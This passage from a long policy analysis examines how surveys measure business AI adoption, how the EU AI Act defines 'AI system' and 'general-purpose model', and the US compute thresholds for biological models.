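The first survey with the new question put AI use at 17.3%. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* records that a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so no one can compare the two versions directly. Allen calculates that the old measure had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about 0.3 points a month. Two more months at that rate would have added about 0.7 points, but the recorded jump was about 7. By this rough estimate, nine-tenths of the jump came from the change in the question.

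The effect of the new wording differed too much between industries for the two series to be joined by multiplying the old figures by 1.7. In professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering firms, reported use rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%. These increases imply that the rates went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

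One plausible explanation is that law firms produce documents, so a partner who used AI to draft a contract could already answer yes to the old question, whereas a manufacturer that used AI to write advertisements probably answered no.

The narrow question could also mislead people about trends. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use slowing in large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, the figure was about 30% by February 2026 and 40% by October. The earlier dip may have been real for AI in production, or it may have been noise, but it was poor evidence about whether large companies were giving up on AI.

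### The European question

The yearly survey that Eurostat coordinates instead gives respondents a list of eight technologies and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them for any purpose. The English version of Statistics Norway's form, *Survey on ICT Usage and E-Commerce in Enterprises 2025* (2025), lists analysis of written text, speech recognition, generation of text or code, generation of pictures or sound, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, automation of workflows, and machines that move autonomously. A second question covers the purposes of use, one of which is production.

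By this measure, 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The American figure for early 2025 was about 7%, so Europe seemed far ahead, but surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this puzzle to what the survey question counts as AI use. About 20% of EU firms use AI, but only about 21% of those use it for production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales. About 4% of all EU firms (0.20 × 0.21) therefore use AI for production, so the United States was ahead on this narrower definition, by 7% to 4%.

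It is harder to say how much of the 13-point gap in the published figures comes from wording. Across European countries, use for any purpose is on average five times as high as use for production. The St. Louis Fed applied this relationship to the United States and predicted a rate of 34% for early 2025, which would more than close the gap. But when the Census Bureau widened its question, the rate rose by a factor of only about 1.7. That factor would put the early 2025 rate at about 12%, closing 5 of the 13 points.

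The lower estimate is probably too low, because one general question misses some use. The Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey from November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of about 117,000 businesses and reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but that workers used it for their tasks in 23%. Some managers evidently did not regard an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business. If all of the workers' use would have counted in Europe, the estimate for early 2025 rises to about 15%, and the wording explains roughly two-thirds of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both ratios already held early in the year.

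Differences in coverage seem to matter less. The St. Louis Fed found that leaving out American firms with fewer than ten employees has no major effect. Eurostat has not covered finance and insurance since 2014. Including that sector would probably raise the European figure a little, since about 30% of American financial firms report using AI.

### Firms or workers

Other surveys of the same economy in the same months give much higher figures. Allen compares the Census data with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which individuals report their own use, and with the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which executives answer for their firms.

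| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | September 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | December 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | Firms with at least ten employees using any of eight technologies | 20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
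| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

The last figure is so high mainly because it weights each firm by its number of employees. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, AI use would be 0.9% when counting firms equally and 56% when weighting them by employment. When Bonney and colleagues weight the Census data by employment, the 18% in the supplement becomes 32%, and the 23% becomes 41%.

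Allen thinks these differences in sampling and units are probably the largest source of variation, and that question wording may be another. Executives may also overstate their firms' AI use because they feel pressure to report it. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Census survey during the months of the supplement. Despite this, Allen considers it the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI. The weighted figure is better suited to estimating how many workers have access to AI, and Allen treats it as an upper bound.

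### A new name for the same thing

By early October 2026 the Census measure had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording then changed again because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The examples in the question also differ from those of 2025.

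The legal concept is the same, because the order defines "superintelligence" by reference to the existing legal definition of AI (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). But survey respondents answer according to what they think the words mean, and "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The owner of a small shop that uses a chatbot to write emails could reasonably hesitate to report using superintelligence.

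In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered that they did not know whether their business used AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the figure was 13.9% after the renaming, but that nobody has established a link with the new name. Other things changed during that year, including the software itself. The increase still affects the headline rate because the Bureau calculates each answer as a share of all responses. If three in every hundred firms moved from "yes" to "do not know", recorded AI use would fall by three percentage points even though no firm had stopped using it.

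The Bureau could find out by giving a random half of the firms the old wording. Hoskens and Debackere (2024), in *Do long and short innovation survey forms yield comparable results?*, used this method to compare two versions of an innovation survey. The executive order would probably prevent this, since it directs agencies not to acknowledge the old term.

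## "AI system": which software the law sees

Companies in the European Union need to know whether their software is an "AI system", whereas a shop owner who is unsure whether the business uses AI can tick "do not know" on a Census Bureau form. Most of the EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of the term, though it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A company that gets the answer wrong can be fined up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice and up to 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, according to Data Protection Report, a blog of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

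### The definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the act into seven elements.

| Words of Article 3(1) | What they require | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software that compute | Nothing that runs on a computer |
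| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, though a system may go on learning in use | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded or that an observer can deduce | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | AI techniques, mainly while someone builds the system | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
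| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Some output of this general kind | Very little, since these are only examples |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects, data or other software | Very little |

A program meets the autonomy condition even if a person types in every input, as long as it then produces a result that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. An ordinary payroll program probably meets this condition. The definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive, so adaptiveness excludes nothing. Requiring it would have excluded most chatbots, whose parameters stay fixed between updates.

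### From a list of techniques to one verb

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, instead defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique from a list and able to generate outputs for objectives set by humans. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The proposal would have let the Commission update the list without new legislation.

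A list like this is easy to apply, since engineers usually know which techniques they used. But the last entry covered much of ordinary statistics, including any pollster's estimate of a margin of error. Sun and colleagues, who reviewed the definitions in use, describe a long debate over whether to define AI broadly or limit the definition to specific techniques. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed to drop the statistical entry and keep the other two. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the list and use wording close to the OECD's 2019 definition.

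The OECD then revised its own definition in November 2023, a month before negotiators reached a deal on the act. In the 2019 version, an AI system was one that could "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The revised version added "content" to these outputs, allowed for implicit objectives, and introduced the verb "infers". The EU adopted nearly all of it but moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition itself. The OECD had only observed, in a separate sentence, that AI systems differ in both. The move helps explain why the two terms look like conditions but exclude so little.

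### What "infers" has to do

That leaves "infers" as the word that separates AI from other software. Recital 12, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives it two meanings. One is the process of obtaining an output from an input, which a pocket calculator also performs. The other is a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and only the second meaning excludes much software.

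The developer of a spam filter can supply emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and a learning procedure uses them to set how much each feature of an email should count, instead of the developer having to write down which words are suspicious. The European Commission links the verb "infers" mainly to this building phase, and the elements of the definition need not all be present throughout a system's life. A filter that stopped learning years ago therefore still counts as an AI system.

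Recital 12 also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques, and the Commission's examples of these approaches include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose rules came from doctors. The lawyers at Data Protection Report see a contradiction here.

The two passages may be compatible, since an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, while simpler software applies each rule as written. But this is only a difference of degree, because a benefits calculator with 300 interacting rules will also produce results that its authors never considered. The legislators do seem to have wanted the act to cover some hand-written systems, because it has a separate rule on data for high-risk systems that involve no training. The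 European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, kept that rule.

### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission's guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition, although some of this software can "infer in a narrow manner".

Basic data processing is the least controversial group. It includes a database search for customers who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending what to sell. Simple prediction means forecasting with something like an average, such as using last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast. Classical heuristics are approximate methods that programmers write by hand. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the positions. "Systems for improving mathematical optimization" include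 machine-learning models that speed up part of an established calculation, such as simulating clouds in a weather model or allocating bandwidth on a satellite.

Few people would want a regulator to supervise any of these, but the Commission's reasons for excluding them are less convincing. It excludes the chess program even though it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques a few pages earlier. The 2026 amendments also contain a list of types of AI system, which authorities use when they authorise inspection bodies, and one entry covers systems "based on search and optimisation". This suggests that legislators thought some of these systems were AI, although the entry doesn't change Article 3(1).

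The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance. The Commission says that a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exclude a hiring tool built on a large neural network if it predicted no better than an average, even though job applicants would have more reason to complain about that tool than about one that worked.

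### The dispute over logistic regression

The most disputed passage in the guidelines concerns regression. Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and lenders commonly use it for credit scores. A computer takes the records of past borrowers and finds the weights that best fit who repaid and who did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the result is

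z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job, z is −0.8 and the probability of default is 31%. Without the missed payments, z would be −2.4 and the probability 8%.

The computer derived the three numbers in the first formula from data, which looks like the kind of inference that recital 12 describes. If a bank manager had chosen the same numbers from experience, the software would only be following a person's rules. The two programs could have identical code, so an inspector could not classify either without knowing its history, as with the pilot plants in the Frascati Manual.

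In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation and systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods. It gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples. The Commission accepts that these models can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. It says one indication of this could be a system's established use over many years.

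Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the financial sector, and banks in particular, had requested the exclusion of logistic regression. The lawyers at Data Protection Report point out that insurers also use regression to underwrite life and health policies, so many systems that would otherwise face the high-risk rules could fall outside the act entirely.

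The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, reads the passage more narrowly. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression is outside the definition only when someone uses it to improve optimisation. The argument relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts making a system run more efficiently with adjusting its decision-making model. A regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit involves adjusting that model, so the ICCL considers it an AI system.

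The ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasoning. Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three is enough. The ICCL calls it "bizarre" to treat a method's age as relevant.

Other parts of the guidelines support the ICCL. The Commission defines basic data processing as software that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. But fitting a regression to data on past borrowers is learning from labelled data, which the Commission describes as a standard form of machine learning. Logistic regression is also better described as a statistical model than as an optimisation method, since optimisation is how a computer finds the model's weights.

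There are still good arguments for leaving regression out. Under Recital 12, the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems", and logistic regression dates from the 1940s. The Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may have seen the act as a response to new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Anyone who has the weights of a small regression can see why it rejected an applicant, which is rarely possible with a large neural network. Financial firms already face strict rules on their models, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

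These arguments would be stronger if the definition alone determined a system's duties under the act. A company that forecasts sales with a regression would have no significant duties even if the regression counted as an AI system, because heavy duties apply only to uses the act treats as high-risk. Credit scoring is one of those uses. Lenders had been using regression for decades when legislators listed it, so legislators probably didn't mean to exempt the most common method. A regression with readable weights can also be unfair, for example by penalising people for living in a certain district.

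The text seems to favor the ICCL's argument, although Bertuzzi's report suggests that the Commission meant to exclude regression. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, when the definition took effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July with the disputed passage still in place. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 3(1). In October 2026, the European Commission's web page *AI Act* still referred readers to the 2025 guidelines. In June 2026, DLA Piper wrote that financial firms were still struggling to determine which of their existing systems qualified as AI and where one system ended and another began. The Data Protection Report lawyers recommend first checking whether a tool's use is on the high-risk list, and only then asking whether the tool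 is an AI system.

### Robodebt

Some of the worst harm software has done to benefit claimants came from very simple programs. The Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt, piloted in 2015, to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and, if the person did not supply payslips, divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year.

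Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, and the software averaged this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the fortnights without work. It then calculated a debt for benefits that the person had been fully entitled to. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

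Robodebt would probably not have been an AI system under the EU's definition, even though the act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. It ran on computers, produced debts with little human involvement, and influenced its environment. But the definition also requires a system to "infer", and dividing a number by 26, a rule that people wrote, is not inference in the act's sense.

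Other laws did apply. Australian social security law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so debts calculated from averaged income had no legal basis. In the EU, a similar scheme would come under national administrative law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects, however simple the processing.

The courts and the government took years to stop Robodebt. The duties that the AI Act attaches to high-risk systems, such as testing for errors before use and arranging human oversight, might have exposed the problem earlier, although one could reasonably argue that the scheme was a failure of administration and not a matter for AI law.

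### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax administration began using a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* described the model as self-learning and found that it treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials did not learn why the model had selected an application. The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded repayment from them, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

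The model would almost certainly be an AI system, because it derived its scoring from past applications and so "infers" how to generate its outputs. The only doubt is that, if its statistical method was a regression, the tax administration could have cited paragraph 42 of the guidelines to claim that the model fell outside the definition.

The use would probably count as high-risk, since the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The tax administration might have replied that the model only chose whom to check and that an official made the decision, but that would be unlikely to help. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

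Here, too, a regulator eventually acted under other laws. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The AI Act would have added duties to check the data and document the model before use. It would not have changed the rule under which officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents over a small error. The model better explains why officials looked at certain families than what happened to those families afterwards.

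### A credit score

Whether the act covers a credit score calculated by logistic regression depends on how paragraph 42 is read. If the ICCL is right, the score comes from an AI system, and credit scoring is in Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses. On the banks' reading, the act does not apply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) address what a system is used for, not its method. According to DLA Piper, the draft treats bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. Systems that detect fraud are exempt only if that is their main purpose. A model that a bank uses to calculate how much capital it needs for its loans is typically not high-risk, unless the bank also uses it to score customers.

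Rejected applicants have other protection. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders draw heavily on it. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give people a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. Both protections apply whether or not the software is AI. The AI Act would mostly add prevention, since it requires checks before the software scores its first applicant.

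### The second filter: high-risk uses

The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the act. Apart from the bans and some transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, the obligations apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, check data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

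A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment under product safety law. The European Union narrowed the second route in 2026. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery moved to a separate regime, in which the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

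Article 6(3) then lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Annex III list. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It must also not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

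Recruitment software shows where the boundary runs. In DLA Piper's account of the draft guidelines, a tool that puts CVs into a common format, finds duplicates or schedules interviews can be exempt. A tool that scores, ranks or filters candidates usually cannot be, even if a manager makes the final choice. An employer cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several small tools, because the assessment covers their combined effect. (New York City's law on hiring software also depends on how much a tool influences the decision.)

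Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of someone's data to evaluate personal aspects of them, such as their finances or reliability. The Dutch model did this, and so does almost any credit score.

Annex III therefore works much like a presumption, but the provider itself decides whether it has rebutted the presumption. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast, have to present their arguments to the Commission. An authority can later check a provider's decision under Article 6(3) and overrule it. To allow this, the provider has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Union shortened the form but kept the requirement because it considered registration crucial for public accountability.

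A provider that decides its software is not an AI system has no such duty to document or register anything, so this way of avoiding the rules leaves the least evidence, even though its boundary is the vaguest. Paragraph 42 is therefore especially important for lenders. Because credit scoring involves profiling, a lender cannot use Article 6(3), but it can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its regression is not AI, and authorities might not find out.

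The act classifies systems by the purpose that the provider intends, which is hard to apply to products with many possible uses, such as a chatbot that can summarise a novel or rank job applicants. DLA Piper explains that, under the draft guidelines, a provider that markets a system for almost any purpose is deemed to intend high-risk uses too, unless it excludes them clearly and consistently. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product screening CVs. A customer who repurposes a product for a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties. These rules seem a sensible way to stop companies from disclaiming obvious uses, but they could formally make many ordinary assistants high-risk.

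### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The exclusion covers systems used for target selection, which is among the most dangerous uses of AI.

The exclusion of military and national security uses reflects who has the power to regulate more than how risky the systems are, as does the federal exemption in California's SB 53. Legislators did not claim that these uses were safe. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and recital 24 describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI.

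The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a police force, the act applies to the police version. If an intelligence agency lends a surveillance tool to detectives investigating burglaries, the act applies to that use. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the agencies that rely on the exclusion also tend to keep their systems secret.

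### When the duties begin

The definition already applies, but most of the duties that depend on it do not. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, a few days before many of them were due to take effect.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
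| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened mainly because companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

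The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union specified in 2026 that a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has reached the market, so a provider can go on selling identical copies.

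A lender that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, even if the Court of Justice later decides that logistic regression is AI. Lenders usually recalculate the weights periodically using new repayment data, so the length of the exemption may depend on whether new weights count as a significant change in design.

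## "General-purpose model": breadth as a legal test

The EU's AI Act covers a credit score because of how lenders use it. That approach does not suit the model behind a chatbot, which its developer sells for no particular use. The act puts such models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the breadth of tasks they can perform.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Only a general-purpose model can count as having "systemic risk", which brings further duties to test for and reduce serious dangers. Neither set of duties applies to a dangerous model that is not general-purpose.

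### Article 3(63)

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, but does not require it. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

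The condition about integration excludes very little, since other software can call almost any model. The other two conditions concern breadth, which has no natural unit. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two, and answering questions about law and medicine could count as one, two or several hundred. Anyone can count parameters, but to count tasks somebody must first decide where one ends and the next begins. The act does not specify how to decide this or how many tasks make a wide range.

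The preamble gives a little guidance. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

### The Commission's working test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a test that providers can apply more easily. The Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. The Commission uses this test instead of a list of tasks, which it considered unfeasible.

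The number comes from recital 98. The Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed a lower threshold during the consultation, when its examples included several models from universities and non-profit groups. It later decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the act should cover.

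Two of the eight models show how much depends on the choice of measure:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9 parameters) × (3.3 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

6 × (0.6 × 10^9 parameters) × (36 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model is above the compute threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text as the larger one. A threshold of a billion parameters would instead include the larger model and exclude the smaller one. Neither compute nor parameter count measures how many things a model can do, and the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality.

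The Commission requires a general-purpose model to produce language because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission believes no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. This is a claim about how models work today, and it is right for chatbots.

The test works much like a presumption. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is exceptionally broad. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

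### Large models with one job

The European Commission gives one example of a model that is probably in scope and nine that are not.

| What the developer trained the model for | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the test, according to the Commission? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad use, on varied text from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but unable to do many tasks well | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
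| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Composing music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
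| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

In six of the nine exclusions, the test gives the wrong answer and the Commission corrects it by returning to the wording of Article 3(63). The test is therefore most reliable for ordinary language models, whose status few people would have disputed. It is also slightly inconsistent, because the Commission says that an image-sharpening model meets the test by generating images, but the test mentions only images generated from text.

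Real products will be harder to classify than these examples. A transcription model might also translate the recording, summarise it and answer questions about it. The Commission does not say at what point these additions amount to a wide range of tasks.

Most of these exclusions probably do little harm. A model that restores old photographs poses little danger, however large it is. For models like this, a narrow range of tasks is a fair proxy for low risk.

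### A protein model

This proxy is most likely to fail for biological models. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a family of protein models, to fill in hidden parts of data on proteins' sequences, structures and functions. A scientist can enter part of a protein, or a description of what it should do, and get back a complete design. This could help with vaccines and drugs, but some researchers worry that such models could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

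Researchers disagree about how large this risk is. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (2025) that chatbots may help more people carry out an attack, while biological models could make any attack far more destructive.

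Whether ESM3 is general-purpose depends on how one counts its tasks. It can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure, find sequences that would fold into a given structure, label a protein's functions, and improve a design step by step. A biochemist might count these as five tasks, while a lawyer comparing ESM3 with a chatbot might count them as one.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 falls outside the definition as the Commission interprets it. A sequence of amino acids is neither text nor speech in the ordinary sense, and the example about physical systems looks very similar. Hopkins suggests two ways to include it. The first is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the Commission never says that the language must be human. The Commission also counts computer code as text, which helps this argument a little, but its reasons for requiring language (communication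 and reasoning) fit human language much better. The second is to find that ESM3 is exceptionally broad within biology. This is more convincing because it relies on the act's own words, although a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and floods might then also qualify.

Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but this seems to be a mistake. EvolutionaryScale lists 10^24 FLOP for its largest model, which has 98 billion parameters, and Hopkins gives the same figure for that model. By the standard formula, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters once on all 771 billion tokens of the data would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, a fifteenth of the threshold.

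The downloadable version would therefore probably fail the Commission's test even if proteins counted as language. The largest version would pass, but EvolutionaryScale already controls access to it and filters requests for safety. A broader reading of "language" might still miss the downloadable version, which lacks those controls.

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, one factor it considers is the type of input and output, and the act gives biological sequences as an example. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this factor helps only with models that are already broad enough. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret generality more broadly or revise its guidelines, that legislators let it designate models that are not general-purpose, or that the EU add biological models to its export controls.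 Letting the Commission designate narrow models would address the problem most directly, since the danger of a protein model does not depend on whether it can also do unrelated tasks. It would also take longest, because it requires amending the act.

### The American limit for biological models

The United States briefly had a reporting rule based on training compute instead of breadth. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23.

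The largest version of ESM3 was about ten times above this limit. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it by a factor of six, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The small version of ESM3 would probably have been below it, so a limit set specifically for biology could still miss a model that anyone can download.

The word "primarily" left another gap. A model trained on 40% DNA sequences and 60% ordinary text would have faced the limit of 10^26, however good it was at designing viruses. The order's general definition, repeated in a proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and were applicable across a wide range of contexts. A specialised biological model might meet none of these conditions. The temporary limits avoided this problem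 by covering "any model" above them. The proposed rule did not resolve it, and Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that the Commerce Department left biological models to a separate survey.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal limit for biological models has replaced it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the administration also delayed replacing other biosecurity directives and lost most of its White House biosecurity staff. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Executive Order 14292 renewed one condition from the revoked order, that recipients of federal research money buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

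In July 2026 the White House issued rules on high-risk biological research. As quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the rules do not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as certain foreign countries. They do apply once a researcher plans to make a dangerous agent that came out of such work. On 5 November the White House set standards for screening DNA orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on model developers.

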